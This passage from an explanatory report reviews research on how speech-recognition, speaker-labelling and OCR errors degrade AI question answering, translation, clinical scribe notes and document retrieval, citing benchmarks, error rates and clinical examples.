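Small errors could cause problems too. Korean writes each syllable as one character, and many words of Chinese origin combine single syllables that each have their own meaning, so one wrong character can produce a different word. Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts that differed from the correct question by exactly one character. In 1,056 of them the error was in a content word, and in the other 150 it was in a particle, a short element that marks a word's role in the sentence.

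On these transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 0.647, compared with 0.819 for the full set of typed questions. F1 was slightly lower for errors in content words (0.643) than for errors in particles (0.677). Jung and Choi don't report how the model did on the correct wording of these same questions, so the questions may have been harder than average. If they weren't, a single wrong character lowered F1 by about a fifth.

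Giving the language model a general warning that the transcript may be wrong is not a dependable fix. Jung and Choi added a note saying that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asking the model to infer the original intent. Averaged over the seven noise levels, F1 rose by 0.006 for Qwen2.5-32B but fell by 0.002 for EXAONE, 0.008 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.037 for SOLAR. The note didn't identify the doubtful words or offer alternatives, so the models had no more information about the question than before. Jung and Choi tried only one wording, and another might do better.

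### Which words matter

The Korean study covers one task, and other tasks depend on different words. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) presents a framework for comparing tasks. It converts correct transcripts of long conversations into synthetic speech, then adds echo and increasing amounts of office noise. Whisper transcribes each version, which gives seven sets of transcripts with word error rates from zero to about 90%. A language model then carries out the task on each set.

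They tested four models, GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open ones, on three tasks:

- summarising meetings, with 281 requests
- answering 2,083 questions about interviews and court cases
- labelling 1,200 remarks from research meetings by their function, such as statement or question

The threshold for each model and task was the lowest word error rate at which the score was significantly worse than with a perfect transcript. In summarisation it was about 20%, ranging from 7% to 30% across the models. Lower error rates may still have made the summaries worse, but by too little for the test to detect given the variation between summaries. A larger sample would probably have given a lower threshold.

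Noise also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4o-mini did best on question answering when transcripts were fairly accurate, but Llama 3.1 overtook it as errors accumulated. A developer who compares models on clean text could therefore choose the wrong one for a noisy setting.

Transcription errors hardly seemed to affect accuracy on the labelling task, but mainly because the models were bad at it from the start. Their accuracy was between 30% and 48%, while an earlier system built for the task had reached 60%. When accuracy starts this low, a flat line on the graph is not evidence that the task is safe from transcription errors.

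Shapira and colleagues then repaired one type of word at a time. In one example, Whisper had turned "employers" into "lawyers" and "weeks or months" into "songs". Repairing only the nouns restored "employers", "weeks" and "months" but left the other errors in place. The software copied the right words from the correct transcript, so nobody could use this method on a real recording, but researchers can use it to find which errors do the most harm.

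To compare the repairs, they divided the relative improvement in the task score by the square root of the reduction in word error rate. Suppose one repair lowers the word error rate by 0.04 and improves the score by 6%. Its effectiveness is 0.06/0.2, or 0.3. A repair that lowers the rate by 0.25 and improves the score by 10% gets only 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, because it had to fix many more words. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the two tasks it could do reasonably well:

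| Words repaired | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| All content words | 0.479 | 0.202 |
| Nouns | 0.305 | 0.211 |
| Function words | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| Adjectives | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| Verbs | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Adverbs | −0.023 | 0.071 |

Repairing names, including those of people, places and organisations, helped most for all four models in question answering and for three of the four in summarisation. The order was different in the labelling task, where repairing function words such as "the" and "of" often helped. This may be because small words are good clues to whether a remark is a question or a statement.

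The summaries show the same effect as the plumber example on a larger scale. Repairing the content words in the worst transcripts cut their word error rate from about 90% to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini's summaries of these transcripts were much better than its summaries of unrepaired transcripts that also had a rate of about 40%. The errors left in the repaired transcripts were in words that mattered less.

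### Does direct audio input remove the problem?

A direct-input model processes the audio without first transcribing it, so it should have a better chance of understanding "Heat down". In the experiment where Whisper wrote "Feet down", the direct-input model could often recover the intended command even when the cascade's transcript had serious errors. But when the transcript was correct, the cascade sometimes got a detail right that the direct-input model got wrong.

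Jung and Choi compared the two designs on their Korean questions. Their direct-input model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose language component is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in their cascades. Averaged over the seven noise levels, it scored 0.055 higher than the cascade on exact match and 0.058 higher on F1. At −10 decibels, its F1 was 0.630, compared with 0.518 for the cascade.

Avoiding the transcript can't account for all of the direct-input model's lead. Its F1 on clean audio was 0.850, while the cascade's language model had scored only 0.819 on typed questions, so the cascade would have trailed even with a perfect recogniser. The direct-input model's additional training is a likely reason. Comparing each system with its own score on clean audio shows the effect of noise better. At −10 decibels, the direct-input model kept 74% of that score and the cascade 64%. Direct input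 therefore seems to have reduced the loss from noise, but did not come close to eliminating it.

Billa found the opposite in English. With several people talking in the background, as loud as the speaker, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5% and 4.2% of its accuracy, depending on the task. The direct-input models lost between 3.9% and 12.7% on two of the three tasks, judging film reviews and answering common-sense questions. On the film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2 points higher than the cascade with clean audio but 5.6 points lower with the noise. Billa attributes the cascade's resilience to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

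The largest comparison is a translation study, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 cascades, six direct-input models built on large language models, and four older-style speech models. The tests covered 13 language pairs and nine conditions, including noise, accents, hesitant speech and long recordings. Cascades were the most reliable overall. In an earlier version of the study, covered in Slator's *Cascades Still Outperform SpeechLLMs in Translation, Study Finds*, only one of five direct-input models, Voxtral, consistently came close to the best cascades. In the current version, Qwen3-Omni does too.

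The results varied a great deal with the condition:

- **Noise:** Voices in the background lowered every system's score by at least 38%. All but one of the direct-input models coped as well as the cascades or better. Papi and colleagues inspected the output and found that the recognisers in cascades often hallucinated, and that the language models then repeated or amplified the invented text.
- **Mixed languages:** Voxtral came first when speakers switched between languages, but its lead over the best Whisper cascade was only 0.3 points on one test and 1.7 on the other. Qwen3-Omni was well behind both on the first.
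- **Dialects:** The cascades' scores were 32% to 49% lower for regional varieties of Mandarin than for the standard language. The gap was 18% for Voxtral and 20% for Qwen3-Omni.
- **Long recordings:** Two of the direct-input models lost more than 90% of their score on full-length talks, while the cascades lost little.
- **Emotional speech:** Most direct-input models did worse than the cascades, even though they had access to the speaker's tone.

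The cascades' overall lead may come more from their language models than from their use of a transcript. When Papi and colleagues built four cascades by pairing speech recognisers with Qwen3, the cascades usually scored lower than Qwen3-Omni, a direct-input model built on the same language model. On one standard test of translation out of English, Qwen3-Omni scored 94.4 and the four cascades scored between 91.3 and 93.1. The main tests also covered only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models now in use.

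Papi and colleagues' noise results are hard to reconcile with Billa's, since both used background voices and some of the same models. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A model can often judge a film review from a few correctly recognized words, whereas a translation has to convey nearly everything that was said, so invented text in the transcript does more harm to a translation.

Direct-input models also mishear words. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) tested such models on transcribing Persian recordings and on other tasks using the same recordings. In tasks that depend on the words, such as translation and reading comprehension, a model's answers got steadily worse as its transcription of the recording got worse. Giving it the correct transcript helped considerably, especially where its own was poor. This fits Billa's evidence that some direct-input models contain something like a transcription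 stage. The error then has the same effect as in a cascade, but happens inside the model, where nobody can see it.

### Without a transcript to inspect

With a cascade, but not with a direct-input model, someone can trace a wrong answer to the recogniser by comparing the transcript with the recording, a user can correct the transcript before the language model answers, and a developer can measure the recogniser's error rate separately.

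Many products that give the model audio directly still display a transcript, but the model may not have used it. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice agents, a separate recogniser produces the transcript while the main model works from the audio. The transcript can arrive after the response. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the transcript "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation" and tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide".

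A developer using Google's equivalent service describes such a case in a forum post, *Gemini Live API*. The developer said "My wifi doesn't work", and the screen displayed "My wife isn't well", but the model responded about the wifi. This is only one report, and the error was easy to spot. It would be harder to detect the reverse, where the screen displays the right words but the model has misinterpreted the audio. The wrong answer would then look like a failure of reasoning, and a developer might try to repair the wrong part of the system.

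OpenAI (2025) suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript, in a separate request that doesn't become part of the conversation. The model can then use the rest of the conversation to work out unclear words, which should make the transcript more accurate. But it processes the audio again, and may interpret it differently than it did when it answered. If the user has since repeated a misheard "Heat down" more clearly, the model may transcribe the first attempt correctly too, and the transcript won't show the original mistake.

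## Medical notes written from recorded consultations

An AI scribe is a program that records a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The standard design is a cascade, as Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a step called diarization labels each stretch of speech as the patient's or the clinician's. A language model then turns the labelled transcript into a note, usually with separate parts for what the patient reported, what the clinician observed, the assessment and the plan. Once the clinician has checked and signed the draft, it becomes part of the medical record and can affect prescriptions, billing and later treatment.

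Diarization, the step that labels who is speaking, adds a kind of error that the reminder about the plumber could not have. If the system attributes "my knee is swollen" to the doctor, the note can record a complaint as an examination finding even though every word in the transcript is right. The risk grows with the number of speakers. In India, relatives often speak for the patient, but most recognisers were trained on two-person conversations.

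*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) reported that Whisper invented phrases more often when transcribing people with aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. This matters for consultations because they also have long pauses, for example while a doctor examines someone or types. Later work by Koenecke, cited by Jaiswal and colleagues, argues that scribe errors also disproportionately affect people with psychiatric conditions.

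### The same consultation with more noise

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied only the background noise in recordings to measure how much it harms the resulting notes. They took 272 simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours of audio, and made several noisy copies of each. Some copies had steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and others had people talking in the background. The speech was 15, 10 or 5 decibels louder than the noise. Whisper transcribed every version, and the language model Qwen3-235B wrote a structured note from each transcript, using the same instructions and settings.

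GPT-5.2 broke the correct transcripts into individual clinical facts, and physicians corrected the resulting lists. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with its list and scored the note from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant the note was "unsafe", with at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk. A separate measure was the number of consultations in which the transcript reversed a negation, such as "no fever" becoming "fever".

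| Added noise | Consultations with a negation error | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| Steady, 15 dB | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Steady, 10 dB | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Steady, 5 dB | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| Voices, 15 dB | 34.9% | 66.9% |
| Voices, 10 dB | 37.5% | 78.7% |
| Voices, 5 dB | 51.1% | 91.5% |

The mildest steady noise raised the word error rate only slightly, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74. A hospital that tested only the speech recogniser would probably have concluded that the noise was harmless.

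Jiang and colleagues give examples of how small transcription errors can matter. One patient said that the pain had been intense "for the last two hours", but the noisy transcript had "two days", which could make an urgent problem look less urgent. Another said, "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the transcript omitted "don't", so the note could record a symptom that the patient had denied. A third could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the transcript had three or four steps. In a consultation about an aching ankle, transcription errors added a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug).

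Lost negations probably explain little of the doubling, though. Compared with clean audio, the mildest steady noise led to 37 more unsafe notes, but only three more consultations with a negation error. Some consultations that already had one may have gained another, which this measure would miss, but most of the added harm must have come from other changes.

The effect was also hard to see in the notes' overall conclusions. Each note included one of three levels of urgency, and under the mildest steady noise this level matched the clean recording's in 93% of consultations. Yet in 44% of them, the noisy version had at least one new critical warning that the reference did not support. A test that checked only for changes in urgency would have missed most of the damage.

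Jiang and colleagues also calculated that this mild noise produced 273 new errors in the notes' clinical claims for every 100 extra word errors. That ratio is less striking than it looks because it divides by the net increase in word errors. Noise can remove some word errors while adding others, so the transcripts may have changed in many more places than the 0.71-point increase suggests. The language model may also write a somewhat different note after any change to its input, even a harmless one, and the test had no harmlessly reworded transcripts for comparison. But such random variation should make some unsafe notes safe as well as some safe notes unsafe, so it is a poor explanation for a net doubling.

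### Requiring a quotation

Jiang and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm at the loudest noise level without retraining the model. The original instructions had already told the language model to support safety-critical statements with exact quotations from the transcript. The new version enforced this in three steps:

- The model drafted the note and attached a quotation to each safety-relevant field.
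- In a second pass, the model compared the draft with the raw transcript and removed anything unsupported. It was not allowed to add anything.
- An ordinary program deleted every quotation that did not match the transcript exactly, and emptied any high-stakes field that had no quotation left.

| Noise at 5 dB | Unsafe notes, before → after | New unsupported critical warnings, before → after |
|---|---|---|
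| Steady | 40.4% → 33.5% | 66.2% → 51.8% |
| Voices | 91.5% → 71.0% | 92.3% → 83.8% |

This improved the notes, but they remained far less safe than those from clean recordings. A quotation proves only that the words are in the transcript. If the recogniser wrongly wrote "two days", the model can quote "two days" exactly, and the error passes every check. The method works better against statements that the language model invented. It also makes notes less complete, because it leaves fields empty when evidence is missing. An empty allergy field is safer than an invented allergy, provided the clinician notices the gap.

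### How clinicians judge transcription errors

The unsafe ratings above came from a language model, whereas *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians' ratings. Several of the researchers work at Ufonia, which makes a voice agent for calling patients. They took 298 patient remarks with transcription errors from 21 real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations in general practice. Two clinicians compared the correct and faulty versions of each remark, with a few lines of the preceding conversation. They judged whether someone who had only the transcript would have understood the patient's condition differently, and whether any difference had a minimal or significant clinical impact.

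Most of the errors had no impact. Word error rate was a poor guide to which errors did, and automatic measures that compare meaning were only somewhat better. The sample may make word error rate look weaker than it is, because the researchers left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included many bad ones, and a measure that can tell good transcripts from bad ones may still fail to rank the bad ones by danger.

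Although the clinicians knew exactly where to look, they gave the same rating to only 79% of the remarks. They mostly disagreed about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. They then resolved their differences to produce final labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions tuned on other examples from the study, matched these labels in 90% of 50 test cases, compared with 94% and 80% for the clinicians' own first ratings. A language model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a clinician in large tests of this kind.

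### A census of three products

A note can contain errors even when the transcript is perfect. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) counts the errors in notes from three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. The study comes from Composo, which sells evaluation tools and so benefits if buyers worry about error rates. The researchers used none of Composo's commercial products in the measurements, and they released their prompts and all the verified findings.

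The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes: 57 mock consultations from UK general practice, 45 simulated US clinic visits and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. This produced 565 notes, because Scribe A wrote two for each consultation and one consultation had a note only from Scribe C. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

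Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, using the full note and transcript. A finding counted if both models upheld it, or if they disagreed and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld it. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Many findings describe the same mistake, and grouping those that a single correction would fix leaves about 265 distinct errors.

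Some of the most striking errors were in notes of telephone calls. Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations for ten consultations where the transcript makes clear that no examination took place. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note had a physical examination section describing the rash. A later reader would have no reason to doubt that a clinician had seen the rash.

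These errors must have arisen when the notes were written, because a speech recognition error could hardly turn a patient's description into an examination. The evidence is even clearer for Scribe A, which received written transcripts instead of audio. Its recogniser played no part, yet 60 of its 282 notes (21.3%) had at least one verified failure. It often left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis.

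Scribe A also recorded a treatment that the clinician had ruled out. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately corrected this: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note recorded "Thumb spica applied". The transcript contained the correction, but the model treated the withdrawn proposal as the final decision. Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. An ECG that the patient still had to book became one performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions.

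For other errors, readers cannot tell from the final note which stage was at fault. Scribe C changed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, to cetirizine, an allergy tablet. The recogniser may have confused the similar-sounding names, or the language model may have replaced an unfamiliar brand with a more familiar drug. Scribe C's own transcript would show which stage introduced the error.

In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. Both hearing and writing probably contributed to the error, because a later stage supplied an answer that the recording didn't contain. If the patient was having a heart attack, the note could have led a clinician to withhold aspirin.

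The scribes also invented names and sexes for patients when the recording didn't establish them. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The scribes had no access to patient records, and a hospital system that supplied the name and sex would probably prevent many of these errors. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

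### From 9.3% to 79.0%

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the census result depended on the instructions to the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 again review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 possible errors. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

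| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The reported result could therefore have been "nearly every note" instead of "one note in three", even with the same scribes. The two instructions differ most on presentation. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while Claude upheld 88.5% under the lenient instruction. The panel's figure is low because such text is usually defensible.

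Clinicians' judgements don't settle which standard is better. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But they also upheld all 13 errors in their samples that the panel had rated important and then rejected. This suggests that the strict count misses real failures. It could also mean that clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error, since the two rejected only one of 46 items.

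The 31.3% is best read as a count of errors that are hard to dispute. It can't be compared directly with rates from other studies. The census included no notes written by people, so it also doesn't show whether scribes are worse than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own study, which found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. They also cite an independent comparison, based on only five standard cases, in which 30 blinded raters scored notes from 11 scribes below human notes on every aspect of quality.

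### Does a signature catch the errors?

Health services rely heavily on the clinician's final check. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, requires users to check a scribe's notes before adding them to the record and holds them responsible for the notes' accuracy. According to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device in Great Britain, and that status depends on the review.

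Older evidence from dictation is fairly encouraging. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 dictated notes with the original recordings. Speech recognition software had transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist had corrected it, and the doctor had reviewed and signed it. The share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% in the software's transcripts to 14.7% after the transcriptionist's corrections and 7.8% after the doctor's review.

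The transcriptionist did most of the correcting, but the doctors' review reduced clinically significant errors from 41 to 21, a correction rate of about one half. One error that remained after every stage was in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor had dictated that the patient should take it every four hours as needed, but the signed note omitted "as needed".

An AI scribe's draft is probably harder to check than a dictated one. The doctors in that study had composed the text themselves, so they could notice a wrong word by remembering what they had dictated. With a scribe, the software determines the wording and what is left out, and most scribes have no transcriptionist to check the draft before the doctor sees it.

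Clinicians can find serious errors in scribe notes when asked to look. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a trial in which 31 physicians at a California health system used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious risk. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

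Clinicians also report errors from ordinary use. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 45 of the 141 who used scribes reported errors often or always, although 78 considered the notes better than standard ones. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors at a large US hospital system submitted through a scribe app. Medication problems, such as wrong names or doses, were the largest group, at 18.5% of the comments that might concern safety. But only 55 of 470 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. These reports show that doctors catch some errors, but not how many they miss.

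Records of editing are similarly hard to interpret. In the California trial, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data completely unchanged. Those notes may have needed no changes, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed in detail. The variation between physicians is more worrying, since their average share of changed words ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in style could explain some of that range, but so could differences in how carefully they read.

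The strongest evidence against relying on review comes from a related task. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a summary by the PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may be part of the reason. Doctors might miss fewer errors in scribe notes, because they can compare the notes with their memory of the consultation.

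If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts in the California trial had a serious error, about 400 would be affected. Clinicians who corrected half of those errors, as in the dictation study, would leave about 200 drafts with a serious error. If they caught a third, as with the patient messages, about 270 would remain. These numbers are only an illustration, because neither review rate comes from scribe notes and the physicians' ratings of risk were subjective. A better estimate would require a study that compares signed scribe notes with recordings, or one that measures how many known errors clinicians correct at their normal working speed. Fox and colleagues propose the second, using their own collection of notes.

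Lack of time is likely to affect how carefully doctors check notes. Jaiswal and colleagues report that doctors in the outpatient departments of Indian government hospitals routinely see more than 200 patients a day, for about two minutes each. Checking a note properly could take a large part of those two minutes.

Omissions were the most common problem in the California drafts, affecting 18% of them, and they are also harder to notice than some other errors. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that a note does not show what is missing from it, so the clinician has to remember the omitted fact. They also warn that errors can spread after the clinician signs the note. If a note omits a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Later medication lists and AI summaries may also repeat a wrong dose from the note.

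Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, collected 44 personal accounts and commissioned a survey of 4,039 adults for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several people had found errors that a health professional had overlooked. One, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in their summary and was told it was a typo. Another, who had a communication disability, found that the notes matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say.

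The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes more cases from the watchdog's work, which the Guardian had reported. One note omitted "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of a type of nerve damage, and the patient was told they had the condition. Another note wrongly recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The article treats both as transcription errors, but the Prozac instruction looks more like a hallucination by the language model.

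Healthwatch England's accounts came from people who chose to respond, so they can't show how common such errors are. The organisation considers it unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. Its survey suggests that many patients are poorly placed to help check the notes. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments may not have involved one, but a patient who doesn't know about a scribe has less reason to read the note closely.

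## Images and scanned documents: misread, badly laid out or missing

Someone who asks a question about a large archive of scanned pages often has nothing to compare the answer with, because they asked so that they wouldn't have to read the pages. A doctor, by contrast, can compare a scribe's note with their memory of the consultation.

Many systems for this purpose use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. With scanned paper, the chain usually has four stages:

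1. A text recogniser turns the picture of each page into characters. This is optical character recognition, or OCR.
2. A program splits the text into short passages.
3. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the system picks the passages whose numbers are closest.
4. The language model receives the question and those passages, and writes the answer.

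### One digit and one table

Suppose a landlord scans a folder of boiler paperwork and asks an AI system what an emergency visit costs for a Model 48. The listed price is £180, but the recogniser reads it as £130. The search still finds the passage because it contains "Model 48" and "emergency visit", and the language model answers that a visit costs £130. The landlord sees nothing odd about this inherited error.

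If the recogniser had misread the 8 in "Model 48" instead, the price would have stayed correct. But the search might then have ranked the passage too low, and the language model might have answered from another boiler's prices.

A table can become unusable even when every character is read correctly. Suppose the price list starts at the bottom of one page, with the column headings "Annual service" and "Emergency visit", and the row for the Model 48, "Model 48, 90, 180", is at the top of the next. If the recogniser treats these as two tables, they may end up in different passages. A search for "emergency visit" may then find the headings but not the row. If it finds only the row, the language model has two prices and no way to tell which is for an emergency visit.

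Layout errors can also spread beyond the scanned document. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. The digitising process had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. GPT-3 consistently completed excerpts from those papers with the phrase, although the older GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 scientific papers. Some of these cases may come from mistranslation instead, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and some of the papers were Iranian.

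### OHRBench

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, the first benchmark designed to measure how text-recognition errors affect both the search and the answer. It contains 8,561 page images from seven areas, including law, finance and newspapers. GPT-4o wrote questions from corrected versions of the pages, and 8,498 questions remained after filtering and manual checks.

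The researchers compared answers based on the corrected text with answers based on the output of six recognition systems. The corrected text gave an average F1 of 36.1 out of 100. The best recognition system, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gave 31.1, a loss of 14%. Even 36.1 is low, probably in part because the answering models were small and received only two passages.

Qwen2.5-VL, the system with the best average, was poor at putting paragraphs in order. On questions whose answers required joining separated paragraphs, it scored 8.8, while MinerU, which uses fixed rules for reading order, scored 17.8. Corrected text gave a score of 18.7.

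Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition error. Semantic noise changes what the text means, as when £180 becomes £130. Formatting noise changes only how the text represents the page, for example through stray commands for bold type or a different table encoding. To measure semantic noise, they damaged the page images in eight realistic ways, such as adding watermarks, and ran three recognisers on the results. For formatting noise, they altered the corrected text directly.

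Severe semantic noise reduced the performance of most search methods and language models by nearly 50%. Formatting noise had little effect on questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered search performance by up to 12.7% and the quality of a small model's answers by up to 9.1%. No table format was best for both searching and answering. Tables in Markdown, a simple text format, were easier to find than tables in HTML, the code used for web pages, but led to worse answers because Markdown can't represent merged cells.

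### Where the chain fails

OHRBench's pages include handwritten, scanned and historical documents. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on difficult business documents. The researchers chose 570 out of 10,000, covering 11 types that cause trouble, such as very long receipts, multi-column pages and tables that continue onto the next page. PaddleOCR-VL, the best of the ten OCR systems they tested, scored 92.9% on a standard benchmark and 78.2% on these documents.

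One of their examples is a contract in which someone had struck out a delivery deadline of 90 days and a penalty of $5,000 a day, and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The recogniser got every character right, so a measure that counts wrong characters would give its transcription a perfect score. But it dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model couldn't tell which terms were valid and attributed the confusion to "drafting errors" in the contract.

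To find where such failures occur, Sun and colleagues ran the same chain on PaddleOCR-VL's output and on perfect text. The search passed ten passages to GPT-5, which wrote the answer. Recall is the extent to which those passages contained the evidence for the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points each measure lost with the recogniser's text:

| Type of page | Recall | Answer accuracy |
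|---|---|---|
| Very long, such as receipts | −21.8 | −20.2 |
| Very wide, such as planning charts | −21.7 | −21.9 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Meaningful visual styling | −10.6 | −41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, the two measures fell by about the same amount, probably because the search missed the evidence and the language model never received it. When an answer depended on underlining, colour or strikethrough, the search usually still found the right passage, but the passage had lost that styling. Columns and cross-page tables made some passages harder to find and caused others to arrive in the wrong order or without their headings.

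The 41-point loss is close to a worst case. GPT-5 wrote the questions for most types of page, but people wrote those for visual styling, specifically to refer to things like underlined text or red annotations. A recogniser that discards styling is bound to do badly on such questions. The loss would probably be smaller on ordinary questions about the same pages, although the contract shows that they can be affected too.

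Some kinds of damage had little effect on the answers. On pages with watermarks, the recognisers averaged 80.5% on text accuracy, yet 90.2% of the answers were right. A watermark obscures scattered characters but leaves the text in order, so the surrounding words often make up for the loss.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with two other search methods. They also had a language model decide where to split the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.2 points with one way of splitting and 16.7 with the other.

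### Giving the model the page itself

Sun and colleagues conclude that giving a language model page images doesn't remove the effect of recognition errors. They still searched the recognised text, but gave GPT-5 images of the pages the search found. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%.

Their figures suggest a slightly different reading: page images removed most of the recogniser's influence on average, but GPT-5 misread or misunderstood so many pages that accuracy was lower than with text. When the search used perfect text, GPT-5 got 89.8% of answers right from text passages but only 54.0% from page images. The quality of the recognised text changed accuracy by about one point when GPT-5 read images, compared with 16 points when it read text. The main exception was documents with meaningful styling, where images raised accuracy from 40.3% to 51.6%.

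Another option is to use images for the search too. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared a system that searches page images directly with one that first converts them to text. The 4,196 documents came from a US Department of Energy archive and ranged from clean digital files to almost illegible scans. The researchers expected the image system to work better on poor scans, but it did well mainly on the kinds of document it had been trained on, and the text system generalised better. The comparison favoured the text system in one respect, because its text recogniser had 90 billion parameters and the image system's model had only 7 billion.

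### A wrong observation under sound reasoning

A vision-language model is a direct-input model that takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Like direct-input models for speech, it has no separate recognition stage but can still make recognition errors.

Suppose the landlord photographs the boiler's pressure gauge, which shows 0.5 bar, and asks why the heating is off. The model misreads the gauge as 1.5 bar. Its answer gives the normal range as 1 to 2 bar, rules out low pressure as the cause, and suggests checking the thermostat. The range is correct and the conclusion follows from the misread value, so someone who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

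This is a perception error, a mistake about what is in the image. A reasoning error would be to read 0.5 bar correctly and still conclude that the pressure was normal.

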